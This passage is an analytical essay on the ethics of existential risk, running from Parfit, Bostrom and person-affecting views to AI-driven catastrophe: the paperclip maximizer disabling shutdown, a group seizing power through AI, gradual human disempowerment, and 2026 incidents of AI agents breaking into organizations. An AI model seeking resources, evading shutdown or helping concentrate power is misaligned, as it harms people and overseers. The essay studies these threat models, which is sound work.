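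The best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length, he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second is greater than the difference between the second and third.

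Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he believed that the second was "very much greater". The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) examines his prediction about lay opinion.

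His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole history lasted a day, the 5,000 years so far would take up less than half a second. Bostrom uses the same reasoning in his lowest estimate of the lives at stake. If a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. That is more than a million times the number killed in the first war.

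Parfit's argument depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. If the long future has value F and the probability of recovery is r, the expected loss from the first war is (1 − r) × F, ignoring the immediate deaths, which are small compared with F. Killing the survivors adds an expected loss of r × F. The second loss is larger, as Parfit supposed, only if recovery is more likely than not. If r is 0.9, the second loss is nine times the first. If r is 0.3, the first is more than twice the second, because the first war already destroyed most of the future's expected value.

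So Parfit's moral claim rests partly on a factual one, about what 80 million survivors could rebuild. Bostrom shares his optimism. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and thinks that anyone who predicts otherwise should explain what would prevent recovery.

### Total and person-affecting views

Total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, supports Parfit most directly, but only if the future contains more good than bad. Greaves notes that some people expect humans to do so much harm to other species that early extinction would be better even on this view.

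On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. These views have the most trouble with extinction when nobody dies early. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagined people discovering how to live for a thousand years, but only if they give up the ability to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and history ends when they die. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, discusses a similar case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes people infertile but improves their lives. In her version, everyone now alive has a welfare level of 10 if all of them take the pill and 8 if many do not. But if all of them take it, a great many future people, who would also have lived at level 10, never exist.

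The philosopher Jeff McMahan regards extinction as the worst practically possible outcome. He argues that if taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of the people who are never born, since everyone else gains. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she denies that this is enough to make extinction bad. Her "loss distinction thesis" says that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some point in it. On this view, the avoidable misery of a child who is born counts against an outcome, but the lost happiness of a child who is never conceived does not. This matches the common belief that people need not have children but must treat the ones they have well. Roberts doesn't claim to have proved the thesis, but she argues that it is credible and that McMahan must refute it before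 he can reach his conclusion.

The thesis reverses Parfit's ranking when applied to his wars. The unborn no longer count, so the second war only adds 80 million deaths to the first war's 7.92 billion. It is still an atrocity against every person it kills, but nothing beyond that makes it especially bad.

Other philosophers think a person-affecting view can give the unborn some weight. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) use Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Possible people could therefore have a claim to exist, though it need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit. If claims add up, even very weak ones would have a large effect. With 10¹⁶ possible lives and certain recovery, Parfit's ranking holds again once a claim to exist has about a millionth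 of the weight of a claim not to be killed. Many contractualists, who base morality on principles each person could accept, would refuse to add up claims like this, so the size of the future matters much less on their view.

The procreation asymmetry is the related view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. Critics say this implies we should prefer extinction, since some future lives will be miserable and the happy ones cannot make up for them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always makes a bad total.

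However, he also shows that the asymmetry makes it hard to argue for survival. Consider three worlds:

- One person lives at level 5.
- The same person lives at level 6, and a second person lives at level 1.
- Both people live at level 5.

The asymmetry implies that the third world is no better than the first, because it only adds a happy life. The third is better than the second, since it has the same people, perfect equality and a higher total. So the second cannot be better than the first, even though the first person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The added life has cancelled a real gain, and billions of added lives could likewise cancel whatever other good comes from humanity's survival.

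### Views that put suffering first

Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it would therefore justify using a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering, so the theory supports human extinction only as part of the extinction of every creature that can feel. Few philosophers now defend the theory, though many hold milder views that give suffering extra weight.

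On such views, Parfit's third outcome might be better than his second. Humans could also make matters worse by surviving. Without them, suffering on Earth would end when the brightening sun boils away the seas in one to two billion years, but a spacefaring civilization could carry it much further. Greaves observes that people who doubt that extinction is very bad are still likely to want a category that includes a permanent totalitarian takeover.

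### Humanity's projects and traditions

Some philosophers value humanity's future for reasons other than the number of happy lives in it. According to Mogensen, one of Parfit's reasons was that extinction would prevent the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress, which Parfit expected in future centuries. Mogensen reads this as judging a whole history only by its highest achievements, and leaves open whether anyone will surpass Shakespeare or Bach.

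Adams (1989), reviewing Parfit's book, strongly opposed its case for a more impersonal ethics. He wanted people to be loyal to a shared human project that includes science, the search for a more just society and, as Bostrom quotes him, "the particular cultural traditions to which we belong". Extinction would end all of it at once, so the second step in Parfit's comparison, from a war that kills 99 per cent of people to one that kills everyone, is very large. The first step, from peace to the war that kills 99 per cent, is large too, because that war would wipe out thousands of traditions that no later civilization could recover.

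Suppose one disaster kills a million people at random around the world, and another kills a million people who are all the members of one people and the only speakers of its language. If the victims' lives and the effects on others are equally good or bad in both cases, total utilitarianism ranks the disasters as equal. On Adams's view, the second is worse because it also destroys one of humanity's traditions. On his view, the destruction of a people and the extinction of humanity are the same kind of loss on different scales, so the boundary between a threat to a group and a threat to humanity is less sharp than it appears in the grid.

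In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) considers the idea that people should sustain humanity because it has value in itself, rather than try to maximize the number of happy lives. This explains why someone might want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves to be valued this way, since it is also capable of profound evil. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy if humankind ended". Few people would go that far, but if Nozick was right, a crime against particular peoples changed how bad human extinction would be.

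### The case against the distinction

All these arguments assume that "humanity" is a sensible thing to worry about. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde questioned this kind of assumption in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. They start from the referent object, the thing whose survival somebody claims is in danger. This is usually the state for a general, but it may be a language or a religion for a minority, or a species for a conservationist. A threat is existential only in relation to a referent object, so the statement that AI is "an existential threat" is incomplete without one.

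Securitisation theory treats the choice of referent object, the thing said to be under threat, as a political act. A leader who declares that something faces an existential threat asks an audience to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, censorship or emergency rule. If the audience agrees, the leader has securitised the issue. The theory explains how people win or lose this agreement and largely leaves aside whether the threat is real.

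"Humanity" is an unusual referent object because it has no government and no agreed spokesman. Tuvaluans, by contrast, can speak for Tuvalu through a government they elected. States and nations also command loyalties that humanity mostly does not, which is one reason past attempts to securitise threats to humanity have often failed. When the head of an AI company says that humanity is in danger, the claim puts the company on the same side as the translators its products have made redundant. It also draws attention away from who gains and who loses in the meantime.

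It isn't clear what the word "humanity" refers to. The paper *‘Humanity’* argues that most people, when pressed, do not equate humanity with all living humans. They think of something closer to a corporation, which exists independently of its members. A corporation can lose any department and carry on, and critics suspect that Bostrom thinks humanity could likewise lose any one people and carry on.

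In 2002 Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters so far, including the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, the chapter of *Calamity Theory* that objects to his high threshold for existential risk, finds the sentence callous and argues that genocide already meets his own definition. People who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently, and they remove some ways of being human from the Earth and impose others. This permanently constrains humanity's potential, as his definition requires. The chapter cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature.

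The chapter also accuses the field of ignoring existing scholarship. Bostrom had complained in 2013 that a database of academic papers listed 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. A repeat of the search in March 2020 found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. It also found 7,166 papers on genocide, which existential risk researchers had barely used.

A later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, objects to the field's use of the word "existential". For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, existence was the lived experience of particular people, shaped by their sex, their race and the power others had over them. The chapter concludes that reducing existential risk makes sense only in concrete situations of suffering, such as colonialism and racism.

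*Endgame Philosophy* quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that, through colonialism, Indigenous peoples "have endured already" much of what others dread about climate change. He lists the collapse of ecosystems, the loss of species, economic ruin, forced relocation and the breakdown of cultures. Many Indigenous people already think of themselves as living after an apocalypse. To them, the claim that humanity entered its age of danger in 1945 sounds like the view of people who had not yet suffered such a catastrophe.

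### Two different quantities

Most of this criticism is compatible with the distinction. How badly an event ruins its victims' lives can be measured separately from how much of humanity's future it destroys. A genocide is as bad as anything can be for its victims, but it may destroy little of humanity's future. In Parfit's case of thousand-year lives, nobody suffers but the whole future disappears. Someone who considers only the harm to victims will see nothing wrong with that ending, but considering only the lost future leaves little to say about most of the crimes in history.

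Bostrom invited the confusion by adding that past disasters "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness", a claim his classification doesn't need. The claim is true if the total includes 10¹⁶ possible lives, as it would be of any past event, but it is very doubtful if the total includes only people who have actually lived.

The claim that genocide fits Bostrom's definition leaves out the word "drastically". The murder of a people permanently reduces humanity's potential, but most of that potential remains. The argument is much stronger for a genocidal power that might conquer the world permanently. In 1941 a reasonable observer could have given some probability to permanent Nazi rule over much of the Earth, so by Bostrom's evidence-based standard the regime may have posed an existential risk, even though the Reich lasted only twelve years. His example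 of a Reich that people know will last a decade excludes this possibility. Preventing genocide can therefore also prevent existential catastrophe, at least when the perpetrators have the ambition and weapons for world conquest.

Declaring an emergency is a political act, as securitisation theory holds, so people have good reason to ask who would hold the emergency powers and for how long. But the theory cannot show that a particular threat is unreal. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would do so whether or not any government had convinced its voters that it was a threat.

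Whyte's argument is harder to answer because it is largely correct. Some peoples' worlds have ended, and Bostrom mentions that several Indian nations were annihilated. But members of other nations survived to describe what happened, rebuild what they could and demand redress, which nobody could do after human extinction. Their survival does not undo the loss, but it makes their history valuable to anyone who worries about the long-term future. Parfit's ranking depends on the chance that a few survivors could recover from the destruction of nearly everything, and peoples who have lived through something like it know more than most philosophers about how survivors recover.

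### A permanent order for one group

Suppose a small group uses AI to take control of every army, police force and food supply, and nobody can ever remove the group from power. The rulers and their descendants live very well but shut everyone else out of power and most of the wealth. This is a lock-in, and it is also a catastrophe for the excluded groups, which together may include most people alive. Unlike the victims of most group catastrophes, they have no outsiders who can help them.

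Whether rule by a minority is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the people it excludes. In an invented example, the world supports 10 billion people at any time, the rulers number 1 billion, and a good life scores 10. If everyone had a good life, the total score would be 100 billion. If humanity went extinct, it would be zero.

| Fate of the other 9 billion | Total (billions) | Share of value lost |
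|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but powerless (8 each) | 82 | 18% |
| Poor (1 each) | 19 | 81% |
| Miserable (−2 each) | −8 | 108% |
| They die out and the rulers' descendants replace them (10 each) | 100 | 0% |

Poverty for the excluded is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent. Misery is worse than extinction at any threshold, and people who give the most weight to suffering would agree most strongly.

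The last row is the most troubling case. Nine-tenths of humanity has died, perhaps through deliberate killing, yet the long-run total is the same as if nothing had happened. A total utilitarian can still call this the greatest crime in history, but not an existential catastrophe, because the deaths are a tiny loss beside a billion years of good lives. On a person-affecting view, the deaths count in full and the replacements do not offset them. On Adams's view, the loss is immense because most of humanity's traditions have ended, though one group's traditions continue.

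The 18 per cent loss in the first row is also too low if self-government has value of its own. *Endgame Philosophy* follows Arendt in holding that people who are permanently excluded from politics have lost something essential to their existence, however well they live.

The rulers would have every reason to describe themselves as humanity and any revolt against them as an existential threat. In the last row's scenario, they would even be right that Earth-originating intelligent life was flourishing. A government that wants to prevent such an order needs more than a rule that protects humanity's total future. It also needs limits on how much power any company or state can gain through AI, and those limits have to apply while people outside that company or state can still enforce them.

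## How economic disruption by AI could become an existential catastrophe

The minority regime described at the end of the previous section begins when a group seizes power. Several researchers argue that humanity could also lose control of its future through ordinary decisions, such as a firm replacing its accountants with a cheaper AI system. If they are right, mass unemployment and existential catastrophe could be early and late stages of the same process, and a government that handled the unemployment well might prevent the catastrophe. Otherwise, a finance ministry can deal with jobs while other officials work on the risks of superintelligence, and neither needs to know much about the other's work.

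### One large blow or many small ones

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single overwhelming event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and illustrates it mainly with Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to turn the machine off, so even without hostility it removes the people who might interfere and uses the world's materials for paperclips. Each computer it takes over also makes it better at taking over others.

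Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems, none of them superintelligent, do limited damage in different parts of society. The damage builds up and interacts until society can no longer absorb a shock, and then a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

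She explains this with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a faulty trading program, and spreads through connections as other programs react to its trades. Feedback can then amplify it. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Eventually the system may reach a threshold at which a small push causes a large change, as when slowly rising pressure shatters a glass.

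Her scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Few new ones have appeared, because AI systems do even their own maintenance and creative development. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of deepfakes have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

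The blackout in this story has another cause, but unemployment makes it much harder to survive, because people who have lost their savings and their trust in government cope badly with an emergency. Economic harm could plausibly add to existential risk in this way, which gives a government an extra reason to care about unemployment.

The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. This is a good reason to think a collapse could reach every country, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. Parfit's comparison of wars depended on the same question. The scenario she describes is certainly a global catastrophe, but she has not shown that it would be an existential one.

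Her case is stronger when she objects to the idea that an existential catastrophe must be a single event. Ord defines it that way, as "the decisive moment of human history". Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty separate harms each destroy 10 per cent of the future's remaining expected value. Together they destroy about 88 per cent of the original value, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Yet each harm falls far below the 50 per cent threshold that Greaves considered reasonable, so a regulator who tested each new product separately against that threshold would approve all twenty.

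Kasirzadeh therefore recommends two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the whole banking system.

### How people could lose their leverage

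*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function, and that AI could end this dependence. The route to catastrophe it describes does not require a blackout, and the economy might even boom throughout.

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and around 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. Companies therefore make what people want without anyone ordering them to. People also steer the economy on purpose, with boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have without planning it, through working and spending, matters more. This influence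 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that also knows which sum to do can replace the person. Firms then have several reasons to make the switch:

- A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not.
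- A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws, and pay social security contributions, for people but not for software.
- Students who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers with even more reason to automate.

Workers' incomes rise if the economy grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, and AI raises output to 1,000. If labour's share falls to 12 per cent, workers earn 120, twice as much as before but a much smaller part of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If labour's share falls to 2 per cent, workers earn only 20, a third of their old income. They may also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy, leaving some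 unable to afford basic necessities. This is absolute disempowerment. Redistribution could offset workers' losses in both cases if the state were willing to pay.

States have also needed people, and their need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with autonomous machines would depend on its citizens for much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens more easily than a state that taxes them. Elections might continue but give voters less and less influence over government as AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians.

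The argument about culture is similar. In the past, a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of the world's content could keep such a belief alive without human believers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models not made by Microsoft.

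Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems cannot be relied on to keep each other in check. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their income but have no economic hold over it. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying against any law that would slow them down. Making each AI system obedient would not solve the problem either, because every system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

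*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same scenario as a flow chart, from more capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met, which is close to the economic way of managing a technology. Dependence on the state is the main reason to doubt that compensation would be enough.

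Relative disempowerment would leave people comfortable but powerless, as a majority can be under minority rule. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on how much self-government is worth. Kulveit and colleagues consider losing the ability to direct humanity's resources an enormous loss in itself. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept their whole account of relative disempowerment without considering it an existential catastrophe.

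### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both papers show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks they include only feedback that makes risks worse and leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as when people form opinions about a new technology, organize against it, and sometimes change its course. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

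The criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her scenario resist surveillance, but their resistance only provokes more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but think they might not manage to because pressure in one area spreads to the others. Resistance could fail for that reason, but organized workers and voters have won concessions from richer opponents many times.

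Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. His "social singularity" is a break in social life caused by people expecting very powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. If millions of workers believe they are about to become permanently useless, they may start a serious conflict years before any machine can replace them, and that conflict could lead to good laws or to war.

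History gives some evidence on whether people need economic leverage to keep their influence. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that most British workers gained little from the early factories, and that wages rose substantially only after workers became better organized and won political rights. This supports the claim that leverage matters, and it also suggests that how employers use a machine is partly a political choice.

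Two examples suggest that people can keep political power even when the state depends less on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies protect their incomes carefully because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy. Neither example is conclusive, since pensioners live among taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegian teachers and soldiers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If that is why it avoided the authoritarianism common in rentier states, then the institutions a country has when it stops needing its workers could matter more than how quickly their jobs disappear.

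### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that AI does not need exceptional treatment. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call AI normal in the way that electricity is, and expect it to have large effects on work.

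They restated their position later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A long causal chain connects a more capable model to a change in society, and people can intervene at many points along it. A laboratory develops a capability, companies build products around it, users learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title. A language model is the capability and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually lead to extreme personalization.

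Each stage can only move so fast, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly even if capabilities improve fast. They expect the same of AI that improves its own design, because the obstacles that matter are outside the machine. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive should therefore not change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

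They also think that the social effects of technology are much harder to predict than the technology itself. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026, which was strikingly accurate about what the models would be able to do but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about their effects on society. Few people expected chatbots to become companions or to worsen some users' delusions, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by 2025. This is a reason to doubt any detailed scenario for 2040, including Kasirzadeh's.

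Since they don't trust prediction, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand many different harms and recover from them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint and fails when somebody gets past it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that governments which neglect resilience now may have to take extraordinary measures later, which would be more burdensome and less effective.

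They point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely independent. The economic argument is about slow adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many readers accept the economic argument but are unconvinced by the safety one.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within a few years, rejects both. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments should not prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the two sides mostly talk past each other. For example, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting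 geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, answered that there is no reason evolution would have made human brains as good as possible at such tasks. But Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with teams of trained people using their own tools, not with unaided brains.

Slow adoption protects against some scenarios much better than others. It makes it less likely that 40 per cent of jobs will disappear by 2040, and it gives institutions time to respond to whatever goes wrong. But Kulveit and colleagues explicitly assume incremental progress. A society could take sixty years to adopt AI and still end up with a government that no longer needed its citizens. The part of the normal-technology view that addresses this scenario is the claim that people will have many opportunities to intervene and will use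 them. Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a prescription as well as a prediction, and so concede that the outcome depends partly on what people choose to do.

### Extinction, collapse and lost control

Writers often go from "AI could do terrible damage" to "AI could end humanity" without saying what would end it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the idea of failure-mode analysis, borrowed from engineering, to avoid this leap. It distinguishes three endpoints. In human extinction, no humans are left. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost any meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way of regaining it.

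A society that avoids one endpoint can still reach another, and each step towards an endpoint needs its own evidence. For example, studies of power grids show that failures can spread, but not that a spreading failure would kill everyone. People live in many places, and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

Economic disruption leads most directly to disempowerment. For it to lead to collapse, there would also have to be something like the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes and a reason nobody ever rebuilds. Extinction would require even more. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, but people who cannot afford to buy food can sometimes grow it. They would die out only if somebody also took the land everywhere and defeated anyone who resisted.

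The paper's probability formula keeps disasters separate from quieter routes:

P(existential) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a disaster)

Here a disaster means a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if one happens. The paper gives no estimates, so the figures below are invented. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent and Q is 95 per cent, disasters contribute 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. If the chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment without a disaster is 2 per cent, the total is 2.5 per cent, and four-fifths of it involves no disaster. On these figures, a government that prepared only for emergencies would miss most of the risk.

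Q can also be misleading on its own. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a disaster from 10 to 2 per cent, mostly by preventing the milder ones, while the overall chance of an existential outcome falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. Q then falls from 95 to 80 per cent because the average disaster is more dangerous, even though the world is safer.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because people who have not recovered from a loss by some date may still recover later. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that handing decisions to machines does not in itself disempower people, as long as they keep a practical way to take those decisions back.

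### How long chains affect the odds

Sceptics often say that an existential catastrophe needs so many things to go wrong in a row that it can safely be ignored. The gradual route, for example, has at least five links:

- AI becomes able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
- Firms and governments hand most of that work to it.
- People lose their means of influence, such as strikes, votes that count, and the refusal of orders.
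- Institutions neglect or harm people once they no longer need them.
- Nobody is ever able to reverse this.

If each of the five links has a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the result is about 33 per cent. Both assumptions are defensible on present knowledge, though their results differ by a factor of ten. The conclusion must be less likely than any single link, so the objection is correct on that point. But even a 3 per cent chance of losing humanity's future would be alarming, so the length of the chain does not justify ignoring it.

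The phrase "given that the earlier ones have happened" matters because the links can share a common cause, such as how careful the world is about AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case every link has a 90 per cent chance, or careful, in which case every link has a 10 per cent chance. Before anyone knows which world this is, each link has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying those five chances gives 3 per cent, but the true figure is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, which is about 30 per cent.

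Splitting one step of a scenario into smaller steps can also make the scenario look less likely than it is. If adoption by firms has a 50 per cent chance and someone divides it into two equally likely steps, each should get about 71 per cent. A person who gives each step 50 per cent lowers the estimate for adoption to 25 per cent.

Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. If ten independent routes each have a 1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. A common cause usually lowers this total, whereas it usually raises the probability that every link in a chain holds. If one failure of regulation would open all ten routes and nothing else would open any of them, the total is only 1 per cent. Anyone who adds up many routes should therefore show that they are independent, as should anyone who multiplies the probabilities of many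 links.

The chain is most useful for deciding what to do, because cutting the probability of any one link from 80 to 40 per cent halves the danger from that route. A labour ministry that makes firms negotiate before they automate is working on the same chain as a laboratory that studies how to shut down a rogue system. This is the best argument for treating the economic and existential problems as stages of one process, at least along this route. It doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which could arrive before AI had caused widespread unemployment.

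### Which links the evidence of 2026 reaches

Recent evidence mostly concerns the early links in the chain. AI systems now use tools to carry out long sequences of work under varying degrees of supervision, though Sienicki and Sienicki note that progress is uneven and that success in one setting does not guarantee reliability in another. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real organizations are evidence against the claim that AI is not particularly hard to control. They show that present safeguards fail, but they fall well short of showing that people could permanently lose control.

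The evidence on adoption is mixed. In the survey cited by The Daily Economy, chief executives expected small job losses, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow diffusion. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to halt development fits the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. But Anthropic builds AI, and a hospital or tax office deciding whether to use it may face less pressure.

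Good news about jobs is weaker evidence against the disempowerment scenario than it seems. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete. Both sides should therefore expect pay to rise in the early years. Only a long period of high wages alongside very capable AI would count strongly against the scenario.

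Every existing state needs its citizens, so nothing that happened in 2026 shows how a state would treat citizens it did not need. The oil states come closest to not needing them, but they still employ human police. The evidence also does not show whether a loss of influence would be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much of the most widely consumed content comes from people. These measures could give some warning if people were losing influence while their wages were still rising.

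## Whether existential threats should come before other problems

A government that tracked such warning signs would still have to decide how much effort they deserve when it also has hospitals to run and poor people to feed. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes the popular argument for putting survival first, which is that a civilization can solve its other problems later only if it still exists. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a very small increase in the chance of survival should come before a vaccination programme that will save thousands of lives. Philosophers who think it should appeal to the number of people who could live in the future.

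### The argument from the size of the future

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. Even if only biological humans counted, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that, for a total utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Extinction would lose all the potential lives, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

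He turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not cover what people do for more personal reasons, such as keeping promises or fulfilling family duties.

The case for putting existential threats first looks very strong when future lives are counted. Even on Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Ord argued that the risk is also high, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing one. Greaves is more guarded, and says only that such risks should "plausibly" be among our top priorities.

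The argument depends on several assumptions besides the universe being large. People who do not yet exist have to count, which person-affecting views deny or limit. Somebody has to be able to change the odds of humanity surviving. Multiplying value by probability has to be right even when the probability is tiny. And if humanity survives this century, it must have a good chance of surviving the centuries after it.

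### Thorstad's objection

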